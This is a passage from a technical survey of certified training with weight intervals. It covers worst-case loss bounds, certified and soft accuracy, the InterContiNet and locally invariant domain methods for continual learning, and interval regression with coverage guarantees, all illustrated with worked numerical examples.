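This is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. For any network w in the box, the logits satisfy z_i ≤ u_i for the wrong classes and z_y ≥ l_y for the true class, so each difference z_i − z_y is at most u_i − l_y. The exponential and the logarithm are both increasing, so the network's loss on the example is at most the worst-case cross-entropy. Averaging over the examples preserves the inequality, so L(w) is at most the interval loss bound for every w in the box.

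The proof requires only that the logits lie in the computed ranges, so it also holds for ranges from a tighter method, such as the linear bounds for interval weights in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025).

In a two-class example, the true class's logit lies in [1.2, 2.0] and the other class's logit lies in [0.5, 1.0]. The worst-case logits are 1.2 and 1.0, so every network in the box predicts the true class. The worst-case cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.598. If the centre network's logits are at the midpoints, 1.6 and 0.75, its loss is 0.356.

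Suppose the true class's logit lies in [0.8, 1.8] and the other class's lies in [0.9, 1.1]. At the midpoints, 1.3 and 1.0, the centre network classifies the example correctly, with a loss of 0.554. But the worst-case logits are 0.8 and 1.1, which put the wrong class ahead and give a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.854. The calculation therefore can't certify the example, meaning it can't prove that every network in the box classifies it correctly.

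Two inequalities in the 2022 paper need correcting. Its Theorem 3.2 compares the box for an old task k with a smaller box inside it, which belongs to a later task j. As printed, the theorem gives the smaller box a worst-case loss on task k at least as large as that of the bigger box. This is the wrong way round, because every network in the smaller box is also in the bigger one. The correct order is

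worst loss on task k in box j ≤ worst loss on task k in box k ≤ interval loss bound of box k on task k

Wołczyk and colleagues use the correct direction when they derive their guarantee against forgetting, so the slip does not affect the method. Theorem 3.1 also has a strict "greater than" where it should have "greater than or equal to", since the two sides are equal when all radii are zero.

### Two sources of slack

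The range of each logit may already be too wide because of the dependency problem. The loss bound adds more slack by combining the lowest logit for the true class with the highest logits for the other classes, even if no single network produces them all. The last layer computes all the logits from the same neurons, so a change that lowers the true class's logit may lower the others too.

Averaging adds more slack because the interval loss bound takes the worst case on each example separately, while a single network must use the same weights on all of them. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the only uncertain weight is a bias b in [−1, 1] on the logit of A. The true class leads by 2 + b on one example, which belongs to A, and by 2 − b on another, which belongs to B.

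The worst value of b is −1 for the example from A and 1 for the example from B. Each gives its example a lead of 1 and a loss of 0.313, so the interval loss bound is 0.313. But when b is −1, the example from B has a lead of 3 and a loss of only 0.049, so the average loss is 0.181. By symmetry, b = 1 gives the same average, and no value in between gives a higher one. The true worst-case loss is therefore 0.181, and the interval bound is too high even though the ranges of both logits were exact.

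This slack does not arise in work on input intervals, where an attacker can alter each image separately. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) therefore define the worst-case loss in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* by maximizing the loss on each example and then averaging. For a weight box, the true worst-case loss is the largest average loss that any single choice of weights in the box can produce, which can be much smaller than the average of the separate maxima. A loss bound borrowed from work on inputs is thus more pessimistic for weights, even when the logit ranges are equally tight.

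### Bounding the difference between logits

Directly bounding each difference z_i − z_y rules out some of the impossible combinations. Gowal and colleagues do this for input intervals by merging the subtraction with the last layer.

Suppose a hidden neuron's value h lies in [0, 1], the true logit is 0.8 + h and the other logit is 0.5 + 0.6h. The logits then lie in [0.8, 1.8] and [0.5, 1.1], so the worst-case logits are 0.8 and 1.1, as before. But these two values can't occur together, because the first requires h = 0 and the second requires h = 1. The wrong logit minus the true one is −0.3 − 0.4h, which is at most −0.3, so every network in the box classifies the example correctly. Using this difference lowers the bound on the loss from 0.854 to 0.554.

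This step cannot certify the earlier example with ranges [0.8, 1.8] and [0.9, 1.1]. If the last layer's arithmetic is exact, some combination of weights and hidden values within their bounds gives a true logit of 0.8. The other logit is at least 0.9 for that combination, so it exceeds the true logit by at least 0.1. At best, this step lowers the bound on the difference from 0.3 to 0.1 and the loss bound to 0.744. Certifying the example would require tighter bounds on the earlier layers.

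When the last layer has interval weights, the gain from bounding the difference directly depends on the signs of the weights. Consider a hidden neuron whose value after ReLU lies in [l, u]. Let p be the upper end of its weight to the wrong class and q the lower end of its weight to the true class. If p and q have the same sign, bounding the difference directly lowers the bound by (u − l) times the smaller of |p| and |q|. If their signs differ, the bound stays the same. Widening the weight intervals raises p and lowers q, so once the intervals are wide enough, p is positive, q is negative and the gain disappears.

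Gowal and colleagues found that merging the subtraction with the last layer gave a small but consistent improvement in the accuracy they could prove, especially in networks with limited capacity. The merge cannot remove looseness in the bounds that comes from earlier layers. Mao and colleagues give an example of a small network in which the wrong logit is always at least 0.3 below the true one, but interval bound propagation shows only that it is at most 0.6 above.

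They also prove that the tightest possible ranges for the differences are enough to decide exactly whether a classifier is correct throughout an input box. The same holds for a weight box, since all its networks are correct on an example if and only if the largest value of every difference is negative. Even with these ranges, the loss bound can be loose when there are three or more classes, because the largest differences for two wrong classes may come from different networks.

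### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of examples that the bounds prove every network in the box classifies correctly, so each network's accuracy is at least this high. With separate logit ranges, an example is certified if l_y is greater than u_i for every wrong class i. With direct bounds on each wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, every upper bound must be negative.

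The interval loss bound also limits how many examples can remain uncertified. On an uncertified example, at least one wrong class has an upper bound as high as the true class's lower bound, so the worst-case cross-entropy is at least ln 2. If the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.693, or about 14%, of the examples are uncertified. With two classes, an example is certified exactly when its worst-case cross-entropy is below ln 2, but with more classes it can be certified even if the loss is higher.

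Certified accuracy can be far below the accuracy of the worst network. In the example with the uncertain bias, let b range over [−3, 3]. The network gets the example from A wrong when b is below −2, and the example from B wrong when b is above 2. Neither example is certified, so certified accuracy is 0%. But no value of b makes both answers wrong, so every network in the box has an accuracy of at least 50%. Certified accuracy is stricter because it counts only the examples that every network in the box gets right. This is useful if particular cases must stay correct after an update.

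For input intervals, Gowal and colleagues measured how much certified accuracy is lost because interval bounds are loose. They trained networks with these bounds, then checked the test images with a much slower solver that is exact if it finishes in time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Interval bounds left 2.92% of these images unproved, and the solver left 2.23%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98% for changes of 2/255. A weight box could lose more, because these figures do not include the slack from choosing a different worst network for each example.

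### Soft accuracy

Gradient descent cannot optimise certified accuracy directly. A tiny change in a radius usually leaves the set of certified examples as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, therefore use soft accuracy as a stand-in while they search for a box. Soft accuracy is the average probability that the network gives to the true class:

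p_y = exp(z_y) / ( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C) )

where C is the number of classes. This probability equals e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the cross-entropy. Applied to the worst-case logits, the formula gives a lower bound on the probability in every network in the box. For the two examples worked above, with separate logit ranges, the bounds are 0.550 and 0.426. Worst-case soft accuracy is their average, 0.488, while certified accuracy is 0.5 because one of the two examples is certified.

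Soft accuracy can be higher or lower than certified accuracy. With two classes, if half the examples have a worst-case probability of 1 and the rest have 0.49, soft accuracy is 74.5% but certified accuracy is only 50%. If every example has 0.51, soft accuracy is 51% and certified accuracy is 100%. In general, an uncertified example has a worst-case probability of at most one half, so if worst-case soft accuracy is s, certified accuracy is at least 2s − 1. A soft accuracy of 95% therefore guarantees a certified accuracy of at least 90%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use soft accuracy only to guide the search, and compute the final certificate with ordinary accuracy.

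Cross-entropy is differentiable too, and Wołczyk and colleagues minimise it when they train the radii. It behaves very differently from soft accuracy on examples that are far from certified. Suppose the wrong class's upper bound is 20 above the true class's lower bound. The worst-case cross-entropy is about 20 and falls by almost 1 for each unit by which the gap shrinks, so a few such examples can dominate the average. The worst-case probability of the true class is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and hardly changes as the gap shrinks, so these examples add almost nothing to the gradient of soft accuracy. If the initial box is so wide that most examples look like this, that gradient is too small for gradient descent to make much progress.

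### Why the objective must reward width

Shrinking a box can never raise its worst loss, so without a requirement on the box's size, the min-max problem reduces to standard training. The interval loss bound is also lowest for a single weight vector that minimises the ordinary loss, because the bound is at least L(c), where c is the centre of the box, and equals L(c) when the box shrinks to c. In the example with the uncertain bias, the bound falls from 0.313 at a radius of 1 to 0.201 at 0.5 and 0.127 at 0.

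Wołczyk and colleagues note that their training would shrink all the radii to zero if it continued indefinitely. They stop it once certified accuracy passes a chosen fraction of the network's ordinary accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turn the problem around:

choose B to maximise its size, provided that certified performance stays above a threshold

If the original network meets the threshold, the box that contains only that network does too, but that box is the smallest possible and therefore the worst solution. They criticise the 2022 method for accepting any valid box instead of seeking the largest, and report that its boxes are prone to collapse.

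The result also depends on how one measures the box's size. The volume of a box is the product of its widths, so a single zero radius makes it zero, however wide the other intervals are. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore report the sum of the radii. But the sum also counts width that has no practical use. If a pixel is 0 (black) in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it can have arbitrarily wide intervals without affecting the loss bound.

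Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw a related problem in their search. The boxes kept growing, but the ones that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early in the search. They suggest that the search tends to widen the intervals of weights that contribute little to the output, while giving very narrow intervals to the weights that the next task needs.

### From a sample to new data

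A certificate computed on training examples covers only those examples. Wołczyk and colleagues list this as one limit of their guarantee, because the network's behaviour on test data can change in ways that are not visible in the training data.

With fresh examples, one can extend the certificate to new data. Draw N examples independently from the distribution that the network will face, and compute the certified accuracy of the finished box on them. Each example counts as 1 if it is certified and 0 if not, so the result is an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be above its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

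certified accuracy on new data ≥ measured certified accuracy − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the deduction is √(2.996/20,000) = 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. A measured certified accuracy of 92% supports a claim of at least 90.8%. With only 100 examples, the deduction is 12.2 points. Chebyshev's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also consider, uses only the variance and can require a deduction of up to 2.2 points for 10,000 examples. Neither inequality applies directly to the worst-case cross-entropy, which has no upper limit and may have an unknown variance, but Hoeffding's applies if one caps the loss at a fixed value.

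This single test counts an example as correct only if every network in the box classifies it correctly, so the guarantee also holds for any network that later training selects from the box.

The guarantee holds only if the fresh examples played no part in choosing the box. Otherwise, the search could have widened the box in directions that happen to have little effect on these examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify evaluation examples held out from training, but their printed algorithm passes the same dataset to the training step and to the search for the box. A strict guarantee needs a further set that neither step has used. Testing several boxes on one set and keeping the best also requires a larger deduction. For ten boxes, dividing the 5% chance of error equally among them raises the deduction from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

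The fresh examples must also come from the same distribution as the future data. If a car's training and test images all show winter roads, the certificate does not cover summer roads, no matter how many images there are.

If no data can be spared for a test, one can instead study how much the training result depends on individual examples. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) bounds all the weights that training could reach if one training example were replaced, and uses this to bound the resulting change in loss. In classical learning theory, if this change is small for training sets in general, then the expected gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data is also small. A certificate for a single training set does not show that the change is small in general, because training might be much more sensitive on another set.

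Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker address this by also bounding the sensitivity when k training examples change at once, for increasing k. They multiply each bound by a discount that shrinks exponentially with k, take the largest product, and multiply it by a factor that accounts for chance. With a discount of e^(−k/√n) for n training examples, the factor at 95% confidence is about 3.9 for any n. The final figure limits the gap averaged over possible training samples, so it does not directly limit the gap for a particular trained network.

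## How the centres and widths are trained

A weight box needs a centre and a radius for every weight. The worst-case loss alone is a poor guide to the radii, because shrinking them never raises it. Two published methods avoid this problem by training an ordinary network first and then fitting a box to it. InterContiNet, the algorithm in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, starts with a box that is far too large and shrinks it until the bounds certify enough examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest box around a trained network that still meets a performance limit.

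### InterContiNet: shrinking a box

InterContiNet learns a sequence of tasks without the data of earlier ones, and fits each task's box inside the previous one. For one task, the procedure is:

1. Load the centres W* and radii ε* from the previous task. For the first task, choose a starting radius.
2. Train the centres by minimising the ordinary cross-entropy of the centre network, keeping each centre inside its old interval.
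3. Freeze the centres, and set each radius to the largest value that keeps the new interval inside the old one.
4. Lower the interval loss bound by gradient descent on the radii alone.
5. Stop once certified accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the centre network's accuracy on the same task.
6. Store the new centres and radii for the next task.

In one run on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With a fraction of 0.95 in step 5, the shrinking stops at a certified accuracy of about 90.5%, and no later training inside the box can reduce accuracy on those training examples below that. A higher fraction gives a stronger guarantee but a smaller box, which leaves the weights less room to change for later tasks.

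A low fraction can make the guarantee worthless. Wołczyk and colleagues used 0.8 or 0.9 on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but 0.1 on CIFAR-10. At 0.1, shrinking can stop at a certified accuracy of about 10%. In two of their three CIFAR-10 settings, the network chooses between only two classes, so guessing would give 50%.

The stopping rule uses running averages of both accuracies over the last few batches, computed while the radii are still changing, so a guarantee requires one more pass over the training set with the finished box. The training loop as printed also stops after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data), even if certified accuracy is still too low.

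Steps 2 to 4 must keep every new interval inside the old one, but gradient descent can move a number anywhere. InterContiNet therefore trains two unrestricted numbers, μ and ν, for each weight and computes the centre W and the radius ε from them:

W = W* + tanh(μ) · ε*

ε = σ(ν) · min( W* + ε* − W, W − (W* − ε*) )

Here σ is the sigmoid. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, W always stays within the old interval. The minimum is the distance from W to the nearer end of that interval, and the radius is a fraction of this distance.

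Suppose a weight has the old interval [0.3, 0.7], so W* = 0.5 and ε* = 0.2. If training moves μ to 0.549, tanh(μ) is 0.5 and the new centre is 0.6. The nearer end of the old interval is 0.1 away, so the new radius can be at most 0.1. The procedure resets ν to 5 after each task. The sigmoid of 5 is 0.993, so the radius phase starts with almost the full interval [0.5, 0.7]. If training then lowers ν to 0, the radius is 0.05 and the new interval is [0.55, 0.65]. If the sigmoid scaled the old radius instead, ν = 5 would give [0.401, 0.799], which extends past the old limit of 0.7.

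In this example, the weight's interval loses all values below 0.5 before any shrinking begins, because the new interval must be symmetric around its centre. A weight that moves halfway to the edge of its interval on each of four later tasks keeps at most 1/16 of its original radius, even if step 4 removes nothing.

Narrow intervals also slow learning. The factor ε* multiplies the gradient when it passes from W to μ, and it multiplies the change in μ when that change is carried back to W. Near the middle of the interval, a gradient step therefore moves the weight in proportion to ε*². For the same gradient and learning rate, a weight with an old radius of 0.01 moves a ten-thousandth as far as one with an old radius of 1.

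Wołczyk and colleagues explain that the radii need their own learning rate because the interval loss bound and the ordinary loss differ by orders of magnitude. Their rates for the radii range from 1,000 in one MNIST setting to 10⁻²⁰ in one CIFAR-10 setting. The high rates are partly due to the sigmoid, whose slope at ν = 5 is about 0.007, so a gradient step at an ordinary rate would hardly change the radius.

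The low learning rates suggest very large gradients. With 32-bit numbers, the default in most training software, a rate of 10⁻²⁰ changes ν = 5 only if the gradient exceeds about 2 × 10¹³. A starting radius of 0.1, the value used on CIFAR-10, can produce gradients of that size. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, that radius makes the outgoing bounds at least 100 times as wide as the incoming ones, so seven such layers multiply the width by at least 10¹⁴. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite this spread of learning rates as a symptom of numerical instability caused by loose bounds.

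### Locally invariant domains: growing a box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first set a limit δ on expected cost, then look for the largest locally invariant domain. This is a connected region of weight space that contains the trained network and in which every network's expected cost is at most δ. The cost can be any measure of bad performance, such as one minus accuracy.

Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so the method uses only simple shapes, mainly boxes. It also replaces the expected cost with an average over a sample of examples. Let S(B) be the size of a box B, and let C(B) be the upper bound that interval bound propagation gives on the average cost of any network in B. The problem is to maximise S(B) subject to C(B) ≤ δ.

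A standard way to handle such a limit is to put a price λ ≥ 0 on exceeding it. This gives the Lagrangian

L(B, λ) = S(B) + λ · (δ − C(B))

which the method maximises over the box and minimises over the price, in alternating steps:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η_d · (C(B) − δ) )

B ← B + η_p · ( ∇S(B) − λ∇C(B) )

The gradients are with respect to the lower and upper ends of the intervals, and η_d and η_p are step sizes. While the cost bound is above the limit, λ rises until lowering the cost outweighs adding width. Once the bound is below the limit, λ falls and the box can grow again. The paper prints both updates with the opposite signs, which would be correct for −L. Applied to L as defined, they would shrink the box and raise λ when the limit was already met.

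The whole procedure is:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Choose an initial box that contains it.
3. Compute C(B) on a batch of examples, and update λ.
4. Update the ends of the intervals. If the trained network is now outside the box, move the ends back to include it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, saving a copy of the box at regular intervals.
6. Stop before the size converges, and compute a certificate for each saved box.

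Soft accuracy guides only the search. The certificate does not depend on how the search went, so a bad search can produce a small or useless box but not a false guarantee.

The separate certificate is necessary because the last box may violate the limit, since batches are random and the multiplier λ can adjust slowly. In the Split-MNIST experiments, which divide the ten digits into five tasks, η_d was 0.01 and the search ran for 200 iterations. Soft accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the update can raise λ by at most 0.01 per iteration, or 2 in total. Whether that is enough depends on the scale used to measure the box's size.

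Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues train on the next task by taking an ordinary gradient step and then moving every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint. This works with any training algorithm. When there are several saved boxes, they propose moving the weights into either the closest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch of new data.

Unlike InterContiNet, this method stores the two ends of each interval separately, so a trained weight need not be at the centre of its interval. If a weight of 0.6 can safely range over [0.3, 0.7], its interval can cover that whole range, whereas an interval centred on 0.6 could cover only [0.5, 0.7].

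After each further task, the method computes a new box and intersects it with the old one. The intersection is never empty, because both boxes contain the current network. However, the search as printed does not take the old box into account, so it can use part of the permitted loss on width that the intersection then removes. InterContiNet avoids this because its formula for the radius keeps the new box within the old one.

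### Where the width goes

An example with two weights shows how the methods distribute width. Suppose the true class leads by 3 + 3w₁ + w₂, standard training has set both weights to 0, and the lead must never fall below 1. With radii ε₁ and ε₂, the smallest lead is 3 − 3ε₁ − ε₂, so a box is acceptable if 3ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 2. Widening the first weight's interval lowers the smallest lead three times as much as widening the second's by the same amount.

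| Box | ε₁ | ε₂ | Sum of radii | Product of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking from radii of 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Shrinking from radii of 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest product | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Equal radii | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The first two rows assume gradient descent directly on the radii, which lowers ε₁ three times as fast as ε₂ until the box is acceptable. If both radii start at 3, ε₁ has reached zero by the time training stops. A large starting box can therefore reduce the radii that most affect the worst-case loss to zero, even when the stopping rule works as intended. InterContiNet's sigmoid keeps every radius above zero, but those radii still shrink fastest at first. The starting radius of 1 on MNIST is large, since a common initialisation for a layer with 400 inputs draws its weights from [−0.05, 0.05].

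Searching for the largest box can also fix a weight at a single value, depending on how size is measured. Maximizing the sum of the radii gives all the width to the weight that raises the loss less for a given width, and fixes the other. Maximizing the product of the radii divides the permitted increase in loss equally between the weights, so the weight that raises the loss more keeps a small interval.

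Suppose the next task requires w₁ to move by 0.5. Only the box with equal radii allows this, although it has the smallest sum in the table and a smaller product than two of the others. The largest box is the safest choice when nothing is known about the next task, but it is a poor choice if that task depends on a few weights that strongly affect the loss.

On real networks, too, the most useful boxes appeared long before the largest ones, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stop the search early and save intermediate boxes.

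They also tried to direct the width to useful weights. In one version, they estimated each weight's importance from a small amount of data from the next task, froze the less important weights and searched for a box over the rest. They tested this on Split-MNIST, where the network had to tell apart all the digits seen so far. An unrestricted box gave 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing 82.5% of the weights raised this to 73%, averaged over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points, but freezing 95% reduced it to 5–7%. In another version, which used no data from the next task, they froze the 5% of weights that mattered most for the current task and got 39%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Information about what the next task needs is therefore valuable, and choosing the box by size alone does not use it.

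### Nearly fixed layers and collapse

The weights whose intervals widen the output bounds most are concentrated in the early layers. Mao and colleagues proved how quickly bounds loosen with depth in networks with random weights and no activation functions. The ratio of the true width to the computed width is at most a fixed factor below 1, raised to the number of layer pairs the interval passes through. In a ten-layer network, an interval in the first layer passes through four such pairs, and one in the last layer passes through none.

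Both training methods use the same kind of bound, so both tend to leave the early layers nearly fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect their boxes to be wider in the later layers, and warn that the early layers of a deep network may have little or no room to change. In their experiments on larger models, they avoid this problem by not putting intervals on the early layers. For CIFAR-10 they use intervals only in a small classifier on top of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network that they freeze after the first task, and for text only in a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. With a single layer, depth adds no slack to the bound, but the guarantee covers only updates to that layer.

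Training on one task after another can also shrink the whole box until the network can barely learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet was highly prone to this on Split-MNIST and that their own method retained more flexibility. Their settings may explain part of the difference. They list a batch size of one million for InterContiNet on MNIST, which is larger than the whole training set, while the original experiments used 128.

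Wołczyk and colleagues found no such failure on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, where the network could still learn at the end of a run of 20 tasks. However, their stopping rule used a fraction of 0.05, so the box had to shrink much less than a useful guarantee would require. On FashionMNIST, the sum of the radii fell much faster at higher fractions, mostly during the radius phase.

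If one can keep some old data, one can compute a new box around the current network instead of shrinking the old one indefinitely. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this when accuracy on a new task stays below a target, using 200 stored examples from each earlier task. The new box replaces the old one, so weights can again take values that earlier shrinking had ruled out, but the guarantee rests on fewer examples. With 200 examples not used in the search for the box, Hoeffding's inequality requires deducting 8.7 percentage points from the measured accuracy at 95% confidence. The stored examples guided the search, so this bound does not directly apply to them.

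Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a different remedy, which changes the first step. They noticed that a network trained on two digits confidently assigns images of other digits to one of those two, so its weights may have to move a long way before it can predict anything else. During ordinary training they therefore also feed the network random noise, and add a penalty when its predictions for the noise favour any class. The box search is unchanged but starts from a better network.

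The two methods also differ in speed. Wołczyk and colleagues describe the radius phase as a small part of training, since the longer centre phase takes the same amount of computation as standard training. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed both methods on two Split-MNIST tasks, fitting the box took 52 of 70 seconds with InterContiNet and 13 of 43 seconds with their own method. Standard training took 16 seconds in total.

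### Training centres and radii together

Both methods take the starting position from standard training, which doesn't account for how far the weights can vary around a solution. In the earlier example, the network computes w₂·w₁·x and has to return x. If it may multiply x by anything from 0.8 to 1.2, and both weights need the same radius, for example to allow for rounding, that radius can be about 0.095 around (1, 1) but only about 0.020 around (10, 0.1). The ordinary loss is zero at both points, so standard training may end at either. Training centres and radii together could move the box towards (1, 1).

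Collapse remains a danger, and rewarding width can cause another problem once the centres are free to move. If w₂ is fixed at 0.1, the first weight can range over [8, 12], a radius of 2. Reducing w₂ to 0.01 lets the first weight range over [80, 120], a radius of 20, but the possible networks compute exactly the same functions. An objective that rewards the sum of the radii could therefore grow without limit and with no useful gain. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

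*HINT* comes close to joint training on the worst-case loss, but does not train the weight box directly. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, converts a short list of intervals, called an embedding, into a weight box. Gradient descent trains the embedding's centres and radii along with the hypernetwork. On each example the loss for the current task is

κ · (cross-entropy at the midpoints of the logit ranges) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case cross-entropy)

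where κ changes on a schedule during training. The first term is not quite the ordinary loss of the centre network, whose logits need not be at the midpoints of their ranges.

To prevent collapse, the method passes the embedding's radii through a softmax, which makes them positive and fixes their sum. Training can then move width between coordinates but cannot reduce the total. The weight box can still shrink, because the hypernetwork multiplies the embedding's radii by the absolute values of its own weights, and training can make those weights smaller. *HINT* notes that small hypernetwork weights tend to give short intervals.

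When a single network must handle all tasks, *HINT* fixes the radii instead of training them. Each of the embedding's M coordinates has radius γ/M and centre (γ/M)·cos(a), where γ is a chosen constant and a is trainable. Since |cos(a)| ≤ 1, every interval contains 0, so the embeddings of all tasks overlap.

Training on a new task also changes the hypernetwork, which may change the weight boxes of old tasks. A penalty discourages these changes but does not prevent them, so the guarantee for old tasks holds only as long as the penalty is effective. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore do not consider the method strictly sound and left it out of their comparison.

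Setting the radii by a rule also prevents the optimiser from choosing zero. Szász (2024), in *Parameter Robustness of Neural Networks*, describes a student project that trains the centre network on worst-case bounds over changes to both weights and inputs. In one version, the radius is (λ/m)·tanh(s·x²), which is at most λ/m when s is positive. This is only partly joint training, because the centres adapt to the uncertainty but the radii have no free parameters of their own.

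Wang and colleagues train free centres and radii together, requiring only that no radius be negative, but they do not minimise the worst-case loss. Their networks output a range of probabilities for each class. The loss uses one value from each range, the same fraction of the way up each, chosen so that the values sum to 1. With two classes, these are the midpoints. If the true class has the range [0.6, 1.0], the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223, the same as for an exact probability of 0.8, while the worst-case loss would be −ln 0.6 = 0.511. Widening a range around the same midpoint does not change the loss, so there is no direct pressure for the radii to shrink to zero, but the training also does not specifically improve the worst network within the intervals.

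For deep networks, Wang and colleagues add a form of batch normalisation that rescales the centres and radii of the neurons' ranges separately, to keep the ranges from growing too wide. A range whose radius equals the batch average can then shrink to a point, so the result may not contain the output of every network in the box. That may be acceptable for an uncertainty score, but it would invalidate a certificate.

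Joint training for regression tends to keep some width, because the output range has to cover scattered or interval-valued targets and so cannot shrink to a point. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* uses ordinary backpropagation to train interval weights for models of physical systems.

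## Regression and uncertainty: fitting intervals around the data

Worst-case training for classification penalizes wide output ranges, because every network in the weight box has to give the right answer. In regression, where the target is a number, width can be useful. If the same input can lead to different targets, no single output is right every time, but an interval can contain most of the targets. The loss then has to balance coverage (how often the interval contains the target) against tightness.

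Suppose a network's output range is [2, 3] and the target is 2.5. The interval contains the target, as intended, but the worst-case squared error is still 0.25 because some network in the box might output 2 or 3. Shrinking the range to the point 2.5 would reduce that error to zero, but the point would miss the target if the same input later appeared with a target of 2.9.

### Coverage against tightness

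Oala and colleagues start from a trained network and give each weight and bias an interval that must contain its trained value. The trained network is therefore always in the box, and its prediction always lies between the lower bound l(x) and the upper bound u(x). Training then moves only the ends of the intervals, to reduce this loss, summed over examples and outputs:

max(y − u(x), 0)² + max(l(x) − y, 0)² + β · (u(x) − l(x))

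The first two terms are zero when the target y is inside the interval. Otherwise, they add up to the squared distance from y to the nearer end. The last term adds β times the interval's width. Without it, the interval could expand until it covered every target.

With β = 0.1 and the range [2, 3], a target of 2.5 gives a loss of 0.1, all of it from the width. A target of 3.4 gives 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.26. Raising the upper bound to 3.4 would lower this to 0.14, but raising it only to 3.35 would give a slightly lower loss of 0.1375. Near the target, the squared distance is so small that widening the range further adds more to the loss than it removes, so the best upper bound is β/2 below the target.

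When the same input has several targets, the same rule holds on average. Suppose the targets are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, all equally common. The best upper bound is the one the targets exceed by β/2 on average, counting targets below the bound as zero. For β = 0.02, the best interval is [0.2, 0.9], which contains eight of the ten targets. For β = 0.06, it is [0.3, 0.8], which contains six. Oala and colleagues suggest setting β close to the trained network's mean absolute error.

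Because the loss squares the distance, β controls the average distance outside the interval, and the share of targets inside depends on how the targets are spread. If the loss used the plain distance, β would fix the share outside. Each half of the loss would then be the pinball loss, the standard loss for estimating quantiles. A share β of the targets would lie above the interval and the same share below, so β = 0.05 would leave 90% inside.

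Loose bounds from interval arithmetic do less harm when fitting intervals around data than in a worst-case objective. If the dependency problem makes the computed bounds too wide, training can compensate by narrowing the weight intervals, and the user sees the same bounds that the loss used. But when the output is an image, the bounds can contain the correct value at every pixel even if no single choice of weights within the intervals produces the correct image.

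### The coverage guarantee

Oala and colleagues derive a guarantee from the rule about the average distance. Assume that training has reached a minimum and that the upper end of the output bias can move freely, with no activation function after it. Raising this end by a small amount raises u(x) by the same amount for every input. At a minimum, such a change leaves the loss the same to first order, so

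−2 · E[max(y − u(x), 0)] + β = 0

where E is the average over the training distribution. Targets therefore exceed the upper bound by β/2 on average, and the same argument gives β/2 for the lower bound. If the trained value of the bias stops the upper end from moving further down, the average is at most β/2, which is enough for the rest of the proof.

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with average m is at least t with a probability of at most m/t. With m = β/2 and t = λβ, the probability that a target lies λβ or more above the upper bound is at most 1/(2λ). Adding the same probability for the lower bound gives

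P( l(x) − λβ < y < u(x) + λβ ) ≥ 1 − 1/λ

For β = 0.002 and λ = 10, widening the interval by 0.02 on each side guarantees coverage of at least 90%. The inequality gives a guarantee only if the interval is widened by more than β on each side, so it sets no minimum coverage for the original interval.

The main text states this guarantee for each individual input x, but the appendix proves it only on average over inputs. The intervals could therefore contain the target almost always for easy inputs but rarely for hard ones. The appendix also proves a weaker result about individual inputs. For at least a fraction 1 − 1/(λα) of them, the widened interval contains the target with probability at least 1 − α. Guaranteeing 90% coverage on 90% of inputs this way requires λ = 100, which widens the interval by 100β on each side. In a convolutional network, all pixels usually share a single output bias,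 so the guarantee also averages over pixels.

The guarantee also assumes that new data follow the training distribution, and overfitting can reduce the share of new targets that the intervals cover. Conformal prediction, an alternative, sets the interval width using held-out examples and requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. This requirement is no stronger than the assumption Oala and colleagues make, because independent examples from one distribution are always exchangeable, although they object that exchangeability rarely holds in practice.

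### Blurred signals and CT scans

The first test was to recover signals from blurred measurements. Each signal was a sequence of 512 values that stayed constant between random jumps. Oala and colleagues used 1,600 pairs of signals and measurements for training and 200 for testing. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network in the usual way, then trained its weight intervals for the same number of epochs with β = 0.002. The output intervals contained 89% of the true values.

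The prediction's position within its interval also suggests the direction of the error, which a symmetric error margin cannot do. If the network predicts 5 and the interval is [4, 8], the upper part is three times as long as the lower part, so the true value is more likely to be above 5. On the blurred signals, this rule gave the right direction 12 to 25 percentage points more often than chance, depending on how lopsided an interval had to be to be counted.

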